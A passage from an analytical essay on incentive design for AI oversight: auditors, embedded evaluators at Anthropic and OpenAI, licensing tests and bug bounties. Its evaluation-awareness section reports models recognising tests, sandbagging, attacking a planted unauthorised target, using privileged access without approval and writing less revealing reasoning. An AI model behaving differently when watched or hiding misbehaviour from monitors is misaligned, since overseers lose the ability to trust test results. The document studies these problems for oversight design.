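A government that hired private inspectors for AI would face similar choices. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a *regulatory market*, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must use licensed private regulators, who compete with one another. Each regulator decides whether to spend an extra 1 unit on good staff and tools. In the main example, a good regulator detects 60% of unsafe companies and a poor one detects none. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to be safe.

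Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. A *bounty incentive* pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Suppose the payment is 1.2 and companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator:

| Regulator | Companies' response | Result under bounty | Result under vigilant incentive |
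|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Safe | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, good regulators lose money because they deter the violations they would have been paid to catch. A bigger bounty doesn't help, since there are still no violations to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, good regulators do better than poor ones. If poor regulators detect violations with probability p, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of quality divided by (1 − p²). The probability is squared because two companies compete in the model, and when both are unsafe, a regulator keeps its money only if it catches both. If p were 50%, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 times the extra cost.

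Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing better. With bounties, companies behave much as they would without any regulators. With vigilant incentives, many, but not all, regulators invest in quality. Some companies drift into being safe whatever the regulator does, regulators respond by spending less on quality, and unsafe behaviour can then return. Strict regulation also has a drawback in the model, because a very high detection rate deters companies from taking risks that would be worthwhile for society.

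The model assumes that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed a violation. If it discovered only half of the missed violations, a low-quality regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 to make high quality worthwhile. At a payment of 1.2, the government would need to discover more than 83% of them. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a separate public body to monitor AI companies. In Gujarat, the back-checks served this purpose, but measuring dust in a chimney a second time is much easier than repeating an assessment of an AI model.

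The model also matches companies with regulators, whereas the actual proposal would let companies choose their regulator. The model therefore leaves out the possibility of companies seeking out lenient inspectors, which random assignment was meant to stop in Gujarat.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

AI developers already use outside evaluators, mostly to test finished models from a distance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes company-wide audits of the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would see confidential material and check the company's claims and practices. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. At the fourth, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible today, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

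They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. An "auditor of auditors" would be able to withdraw accreditation, which would give auditors something to lose, as the vigilant incentive requires. It would resemble the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

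*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on evaluators who work inside the company, with access similar to that of its safety staff. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already use on-site inspectors. The paper recommends continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings it merely disliked. It would also have to explain any refusal of access, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board and eventually to a government body.

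Having inspectors continuously present largely removes the problem of how often to inspect, but it doesn't settle who chooses them or what they may report. The law has so far done little about either. Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois law under which large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. If the developer selects and pays that auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old audit system.

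### The access Anthropic and OpenAI granted

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, although it acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better and said neither existed yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but they share so much business that it still has a reason to keep Anthropic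 happy.

The access announced in October went to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies' models. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

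METR's reports show how much a developer's right to redact can matter. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or cut *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. That review drew only on a report Anthropic had written itself. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much deeper access to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could check little of its reasoning.

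*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced OpenAI's programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no fee, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the individual staff. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including those results.

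| Assessor | Who selects it | Who pays | What the developer can keep from the public | Where a bad finding goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard yet | No common standard yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Sensitive information | Public report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Confidential information; all results on internal-only models | Board committee; public report on released models |

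Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

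Critics argued that this was much less than employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access doesn't merit that description. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

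The rule about employees affects incentives as well as accuracy. An employee who knows the developer cut corners can't easily tell an assessor in confidence if the assessor must first inform the employer. The right to disclose refusals helps, because readers can treat an unexplained gap as a bad sign. It helps less when a developer has legitimate secrets, because readers can't tell whether the developer is hiding a danger or a trade secret.

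### After a bad finding

In the inspection game, a developer who is caught loses 40. These voluntary arrangements rely mainly on embarrassment and pressure from boards, customers and governments. Suppose an assessor who is always present would notice 60% of cut corners, and confidentiality rules keep half of those from the public. The chance of exposure is then 30%, so the loss from exposure must be more than 33 to outweigh a gain of 10.

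An inspection may lead the developer to revise its own account of the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI automating research. METR drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version with changes that METR had anticipated in its review. In November METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator can thus publicly disagree with the developer it inspects, but a corrected document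 is a much weaker consequence than a fine or a delayed release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Assessment can also reduce risk without any penalty when the developer wants to know about the problem. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A developer has good reason to fix such faults without being threatened with a penalty. The inspection game applies only when the safe course would hurt the developer, for instance when a bad result would delay a release while competitors went ahead.

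### Capture without bribes

*Capture* means that an inspector comes to serve the interests of those it inspects, often without bribery, through friendships, hopes of a later job or dependence on their cooperation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has been captured. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

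METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold counts against the strongest form of this argument. It doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders can see only the criticisms METR made, not any it softened or missed. The threat of losing access seems the more serious problem, since it exists even if every evaluator is honest. METR's influence depends on its access, so it has a reason to save its harshest judgments for the cases that matter most. Cutting off that access would embarrass Anthropic too, which gives METR some protection.

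Goodfire is a commercial example of the same concern. Its work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing access rights in advance, which would weaken the threat of expulsion. Pooled funding would remove the financial pressure, and waiting periods would make the prospect of a job less tempting. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI assigns assessors at random. Random assignment would be difficult at present because few organizations have the expertise, and several of them already work for these two companies. It would become practical only with more auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme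 to increase the supply.

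## Licensing tests that only compliant developers find worth taking

Inspectors have to go and look for violations. A regulator that licenses AI models can instead set terms under which developers with unsafe models have no reason to apply. Suppose a developer pays a fee of 1 for a test and gets a licence worth 3 if its model passes. A *compliant* model, meaning one that meets the regulator's requirement, passes 90% of the time. A non-compliant one passes 20% of the time, through luck or gaps in the test. Each developer knows which kind it has and can expect these average gains:

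| Developer | Licence worth 3 | Licence worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (90% pass) | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Non-compliant (20% pass) | −0.4 | 0.2 |

When the licence is worth 3, only compliant developers apply, so every licensed model is compliant even though the test makes mistakes. When it is worth 6, the test is just as accurate, but a lucky pass is valuable enough that non-compliant developers apply too, and one in five of them gets a licence.

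As with the choice between two contracts, this is a form of screening, but here developers reveal their type by applying or staying away. It works when

non-compliant pass rate × licence value ≤ fee < compliant pass rate × licence value.

With a fee of 1, the condition holds for licences worth between about 1.1 and 5. If a licence is worth more than that, the regulator has to raise the fee, punish failure or improve the test. For a licence worth 6, raising the fee to 1.2 is enough. Keeping the fee at 1 and adding a penalty of 0.25 for failing also works, and the penalty falls mostly on non-compliant developers because they fail eight times as often. For a licence worth 60, the fee would have to be 12, or the penalty 13.75. Charging everyone 12 would shut out a compliant developer whose licence is worth 3, so the fee should depend on the size of each developer's market.

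A stricter test can also drive away compliant developers. If it cut the pass rates to 2% for non-compliant developers and 30% for compliant ones, a compliant developer with a licence worth 3 would lose 0.1 on average by taking the test, and so would stay away.

The calculation assumes that developers know whether their models comply. A developer that thinks its model has an even chance of complying expects to pass 55% of the time and gain 0.65, so it applies. With a licence worth 3, any developer that puts the chance of compliance above about 19% will also apply. The fee therefore keeps out an unsafe model only if its developer is fairly sure the model is unsafe.

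### Drug trials as bets

The idea comes from work on drug approval, where a company usually knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works. Tetenov (2016) modelled a regulator and a company that decides whether to pay for an experiment. According to *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021), he found that a regulator who wants the best worst-case result should use only rules under which a company with an ineffective product cannot expect to recover the experiment's cost.

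Ordinary significance tests don't guarantee that only compliant developers will find them worth taking. They limit the chance that an ineffective drug passes, often to 5%, regardless of how much approval is worth. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that a company may therefore gain by running a trial on a drug it knows is a placebo.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that tests an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the false approval rate to 0.5% would make testing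 an ineffective drug unprofitable again.

They also estimate what a company could expect from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. They assume that the trials cost $50 million in total:

| Rule | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
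|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The FDA uses more judgment than these rules allow. Estimates of trial costs also vary widely. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes a cost of $200 million, which would reduce the $444 million in the table to $294 million. A higher cost raises the market size at which deterrence fails, but a large enough market still makes a placebo worth testing.

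In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), Bates and the same three colleagues recommend a false approval rate of about a quarter of the ratio of the trial's cost to the revenue from approval. For a fee of 1 and a licence worth 3, that would be about 8%, well below the 33% at which deterrence fails. They also consider companies that dislike risk. Those with ineffective drugs still stay away, but some with effective drugs may too.

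The regulator could also grant partial licences, letting a company earn more when the evidence is stronger, for example by allowing sales to more people. Bates and colleagues show that such a scheme deters every company with an ineffective product exactly when the permitted earnings equal the fee multiplied by an *e-value*, a score for the evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective. In the AI example, a pass could score 5 and a failure 0, since a non-compliant model's average would then be 1. With a fee of 1, the licence could be worth up to 5, the same limit as before.

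The result holds only if the regulator can limit what a licence is worth. The FDA does not cap prices or profits, so it can respond to a very profitable drug only by demanding better evidence. An AI regulator could perhaps limit a model's uses or number of users. It may also need to charge a substantial fee, because testing a model can cost far less than a drug trial.

### Which requirements a licence can enforce

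Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when an AI regulator can deter every non-compliant developer without deterring any compliant one. The regulator can see a model's outputs but not how it works. A developer's type is its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each result its service could produce in the regulator's test. The regulator's requirement classifies each possible evidence distribution as compliant or non-compliant.

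Developers pay an entry fee and choose from a menu of licences. Each licence sets the most that the developer may earn after each possible result, up to an overall cap that is higher than the fee. The menu has to meet two conditions:

- *Obedience*: no licence on the menu gives a non-compliant developer expected earnings above the fee.
- *Feasibility*: at least one licence on the menu gives each compliant developer expected earnings above the fee.

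Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both conditions if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a convex and closed set. *Convex* means any mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. *Closed* means the set includes its boundary, so a developer exactly at the threshold counts as non-compliant.

Convexity matters because a developer can combine two failing models into a service that passes. Suppose a medical chatbot must answer more than 70% of questions correctly in English and more than 70% in Spanish. Model A gets 95% right in English and 60% in Spanish, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. The developer tosses a coin for each question to decide which model answers it. The combined service gets 77.5% right in both languages and meets the requirement, though neither model has improved.

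No licence based on a single answer can be profitable for the combined service but unprofitable for both models. Its expected value for the combined service is the average of its expected values for A and B, so if neither of those exceeds the fee, the average can't either. The regulator must therefore either turn away a service that meets the requirement or make the licence profitable for at least one model that fails it.

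The same averaging argument shows that the set of distributions a menu deters is always convex. The set is also closed, because if the expected payoff is at most the fee for every distribution in a convergent sequence, it is at most the fee for the limit too. Conversely, if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, then for any compliant distribution there is a score with a higher average under that distribution than under any non-compliant one. The regulator can rescale this score so that the compliant developer expects more than the fee and no non-compliant developer does.

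Many requirements compare a measure of performance with a threshold. For these, the theorem implies that a suitable menu exists for every threshold if and only if the measure is lower semicontinuous, a technical condition that makes the set closed, and *quasi-convex*, meaning that a mixture never scores higher than its best component. Average accuracy meets both conditions, but accuracy in the worse language is not quasi-convex, because A and B each score 60% and their mixture scores 77.5%.

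The set of models that fail a checklist is usually not convex, even if the set that fails each item is. Suppose the checklist requires a model to pass a test in English and another in Spanish. The models that fail in English form a convex set, and so do those that fail in Spanish. But a developer is non-compliant if its model fails either test, so the regulator has to deter the union of the two sets, which may not be convex because a mixture of one model from each may pass both tests.

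Singh and colleagues suggest that the regulator could treat every such mixture as non-compliant, which enlarges the non-compliant set to its *convex hull*. This makes obedience possible again but excludes some compliant developers. In the chatbot example, a model that scores 100% in one language and 70% in the other fails. An equal mixture of two such models scores 85% in both languages, so the regulator would in effect have to demand an average above 85%. A developer with 80% in each language would meet both original requirements but find no licence worth the fee. Replacing the checklist with a required average of 70% would avoid this, but model A would then qualify despite scoring 60% in Spanish.

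These problems with checklists are smaller when the regulator has plenty of evidence and judges it as a whole instead of rewarding each answer separately. With 1,000 questions in each language, it could measure the two accuracies separately. Models A and B would almost certainly fail, and the service that tosses a coin for each question would almost certainly pass. The theorem still applies, but each "result" is now a complete test. A mixture of A and B is now a developer that tosses one coin before the test and uses the same model throughout, and that developer would fail either way.

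### Experiments with these licences

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulate a regulator that prohibits three evidence distributions. Each gives a different one of three possible results a probability of 30% and the other two 35%. A developer mixes the distributions equally, so every result has a probability of one in three. A regulator that tests only against the three listed distributions grants the developer a profitable licence, while one that also tests against all their mixtures does not. Whether the first regulator has made a mistake depends on whether it meant to prohibit the mixture.

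The second experiment uses photographs of land birds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well from the background alone. The regulator wants to keep out models that do this. The entry fee is 15, and a licence can be worth at most 250. After 300 images used to set up the test, the licence of a model trained to avoid the shortcut grows to 250, while the developer of an ordinary model never recovers the fee. Most of the difference comes from hard cases such as waterbirds on land. However, the regulator built its set of prohibited distributions from an ordinary model of the same kind, mixed with random guessing. A real regulator would seldom know so precisely how a bad model behaves.

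The third experiment sets a fairness rule that the rates at which a model gives a positive prediction to two groups must differ by less than 0.6, a very loose standard. The regulator doesn't need a list of unfair distributions here, because the licence grows or shrinks with each pair of predictions. Non-compliant developers stay away, but so do some compliant ones, because the regulator's measure overstates the gap. If the two groups' predictions are independent, a true gap of 0.5 appears as 0.58 on average. A developer with a true gap of 0.5 finds the licence unprofitable, while one with a gap of 0.45 takes part.

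### Paying developers to exceed the standard

A licence rewards developers for reaching the required level of safety and gives them no reason to go further. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes making them compete for premiums, such as tax credits or faster review. Each developer spends money on making its model safer and submits it to the regulator. The regulator rejects any model below the required level, pairs the rest at random, and gives a premium to the developer of the safer model in each pair. This is an *all-pay auction*, because developers spend their money whether or not they win.

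Suppose the premium is worth different amounts to different developers, spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. In equilibrium, a developer that values the premium at v spends v² more than it needs to reach the threshold. At a value of 0.4, it spends an extra 0.16 and wins the premium 80% of the time, for an expected net gain of 0.16. Without the premium, it would spend nothing extra.

Bornstein and colleagues report up to 15% more participation and 20% more spending on compliance than with a simple threshold. They calculated these figures by applying their formulas to assumed distributions of developers' valuations. Participation rises because the premium attracts developers for whom a licence alone would not cover the cost of complying.

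The design relies on two main assumptions. The first is that spending more always increases compliance. Bornstein and colleagues support it with one case, a model that classifies faces by gender. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This shows that paying for more balanced data can improve fairness in one task, but not that a developer can protect against every dangerous behaviour by spending more.

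The second assumption is that the regulator's test data come from the same distribution as the developer's. Even if they do, the test data may differ from the data the model receives in use. Bornstein and colleagues leave a realistic test procedure to future work, suggesting access to the model, audits and the threat of legal action. The premium makes the lack of such a procedure more serious, because it rewards higher scores whether they come from a safer model or better preparation for the test.

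### Models that recognise a test

Licences and auctions rely on a model behaving in use much as it does in the test. This is doubtful for AI models with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two ways this ability can distort results. A model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may act more cooperatively on a test of behaviour than it would after release.

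*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions about whether a given record came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model did best. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models.

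This measures what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Separate evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when a test offered it a tempting opportunity. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026),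 one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on awareness, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect the boundary or may have recognised the trap. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should also consider its findings on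 evaluation awareness.

In the licensing example, screening can fail even if a non-compliant model recognises only a small fraction of tests. Suppose it behaves like a compliant model whenever it recognises one. Once it recognises more than 19% of tests, its pass rate rises above one in three, and applying for a licence worth 3 becomes profitable. If it recognises every test, it passes 90% of the time, exactly like a compliant model, because the test no longer measures how it behaves outside testing. A higher fee can deter developers who rely on luck, but it can't help here, because any fee high enough to deter non-compliant developers would also deter compliant ones.

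The developer may apply in good faith, not knowing that its model behaves differently in use than in testing, or it may arrange the difference deliberately. Singh and colleagues allow for services that send each request to one of several models. A developer could use such a system to send anything that looks like a test to its safest model.

### Repeated and unannounced tests

Repeating a test reduces the role of luck. If a model must pass three independent tests, a compliant one succeeds 73% of the time and a non-compliant one only 0.8% of the time. A fee of 1 would then deter non-compliant developers unless the licence was worth more than 125, compared with 5 for a single test.

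The benefit disappears if developers can retake the test without paying again. With a licence worth 3, a non-compliant developer that needs to pass only one of two attempts succeeds 36% of the time and gains 0.08 on average. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts that are unprofitable for such a developer no matter when it stops. The regulator keeps a running score that averages at most 1 for a non-compliant developer at any stopping point, so the chance that the score ever reaches a given level is at most 1 divided by that level.

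The regulator can therefore grant the licence in stages. With a fee of 1, it could allow earnings of 2 when the score first reaches 4 and a further 10 when it reaches 20. A non-compliant developer can expect at most 0.5 from each stage, so it never expects a profit. A compliant developer can start earning after the first stage. The scheme assumes that the developer's type stays fixed, so evidence about one version of a model would not automatically count towards the next.

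Repeated testing also helps when a model recognises some tests but not all. A model that recognises 80% of tests has about an 11% chance of recognising all ten in a series, if its mistakes are independent. If it misbehaves in the tests it doesn't recognise, the regulator will probably see at least one failure. But if all ten share the same telltale feature, the model may recognise them all, in which case the extra tests add nothing.

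Unannounced tests therefore have to look like ordinary use. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last messages and has the model under test write new ones. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced nine messages, traces of the original model remained and affected how test-like the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test.

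OpenAI used a related approach to simulate GPT-6 Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. This evidence is more realistic than a planted trap. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the improvement may reflect less revealing reasoning. OpenAI adds that the results are weaker evidence about use outside the company.

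A regulator can avoid having to disguise a test by reviewing a random sample of real use after it grants the licence. It would need access to records of that use and a penalty large enough to deter violations. Suppose a non-compliant model recognises every test, so its developer expects to gain 1.7 from a licence worth 3. If later reviews catch 20% of such developers once they have a licence, the penalty must exceed about 9.4 to deter them. If reviews catch 60%, a penalty of about 3.2 is enough.

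## Paying people to report vulnerabilities and violations

A regulator's test can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Software companies look for other faults partly by paying outsiders. In a *bug bounty* programme, a company (the vendor) promises a reward to anyone who finds a security flaw, or vulnerability, in its products and reports it privately. The researchers who take part include full-time professionals, academics and hobbyists.

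Information about a vulnerability is hard to trade because a researcher can't show what it is worth without revealing it, and the vendor can't judge a report's value until its engineers have checked it. A published price list reassures the researcher if the vendor has a record of paying, but the vendor must still check the reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's engineers assess every report and that most lead to no confirmed bug.

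### A race for the same flaw

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race between researchers and criminal attackers to find flaws in a vendor's software. The vendor first chooses when to release the software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search, and only the first to find a flaw is rewarded. An attacker gains the money the flaw can bring in, for example through extortion or a sale, while a researcher gains the bounty and a better reputation.

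Suppose two researchers and one attacker search software that has a 50% chance of containing a severe flaw. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker gains 8 and the vendor loses 30. A researcher who finds it first gains the bounty plus reputation worth 2. Each searcher's chance of being first is one third, multiplied by one plus the difference between their own effort and the average effort of the other two. If the cost of effort is its square, each searcher's best effort is one twelfth of their prize. The vendor can then expect these costs:

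| Bounty | Attacker's chance of finding an existing flaw first | Expected loss from attack | Expected bounty payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 33% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 25% | 3.75 | 3.375 | 7.125 |

The best bounty for the vendor is 6, although 9 would stop more attacks. With these search costs, the best bounty rises by 0.5 for every extra 1 that the vendor could lose or the attacker could gain. It falls by 0.5 for every extra 1 of reputation, so public credit can partly replace cash. But the vendor counts only its own losses. If an attack also cost users 6, a bounty of 9 would be best for the vendor and users together.

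A bounty can also create moral hazard. In a model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a vendor with a worthwhile bounty programme releases its software earlier, with less testing, because researchers will catch some of the remaining flaws. They caution that this result may not hold in practice, where it depends on how quickly the vendor can check reports and distribute fixes.

### When selling pays better than reporting

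Researchers in this model never become attackers, but a real researcher could sell a flaw to one. For someone who cares only about money and reputation, selling is better when

chance of payment × sale price − expected punishment > chance of acceptance × bounty + value of reputation.

Suppose a vendor offers $10,000 for a flaw and accepts 80% of genuine reports, and the researcher gets credit worth $2,000 either way. Reporting is then worth $10,000 on average. A criminal buyer offers $50,000 but pays only half the time, and the seller runs a 10% risk of a punishment equivalent to losing $100,000. Selling is therefore worth $15,000 on average, so a researcher will report the flaw only if they would give up at least $5,000 to avoid selling to a criminal. The vendor could make reporting worth as much as selling by raising the bounty to $16,250. This is far below the criminal's price because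 the vendor pays more reliably and the researcher doesn't risk punishment.

Unfair rejections weaken the advantage of legitimate bounties over the black market. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes reports of leaked private keys that went unpaid because reviewers demanded proof that only an actual attack could have provided. It also cites research that found underground prices similar to or higher than legitimate bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) recommends making transactions smoother and less uncertain so that fewer researchers turn to the black market.

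### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months starting in July. The records covered 957 bugs reported by 487 researchers.

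After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, it received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 37%. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards, which received 367 bugs from 199 researchers, showed no significant change. But the total could already have been rising, so a stricter test fits a trend line on each side of July 2024 and measures the jump between them. For all bugs, the estimated jump is about 10 a month (95% confidence interval −8 to 28), which is weak evidence that higher rewards increased the total. The evidence is stronger for the top tier, where the estimated jump of 2.3 bugs a month would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028).

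Wang and colleagues also calculate the *elasticity* of supply, which is the percentage rise in bugs divided by the percentage rise in the average reward paid:

| Type of bug | Extra bugs a month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most important systems | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Reported exceptionally well | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

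The first figure is based on too few bugs to be precise. The last is more precise and much less favorable to the policy. Reports of severe bugs rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average reward for them rose from $2,292 to $7,558. Even if the higher rewards caused the entire increase in reports, Google paid about $17,000 for each additional severe bug, because it also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway. That may still be worth the money if the alternative is a serious attack.

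The number of newcomers did not rise noticeably, but a few of them were unusually productive, and existing researchers turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, Google gained partly by drawing researchers away from other vendors, much as guarding one airport may divert an attacker to another.

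Earlier evidence from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies, suggested money mattered less. Oyama and colleagues report that Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied more than 3,800 monthly records of programmes there and found a low median elasticity. Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers were motivated mainly by things other than money. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 HackerOne programmes and found that novelty also influenced researchers. Discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme would receive about a quarter as many bugs in week 32 as in week 1. Researchers moved to newer programmes even though later bugs earned higher rewards on average.

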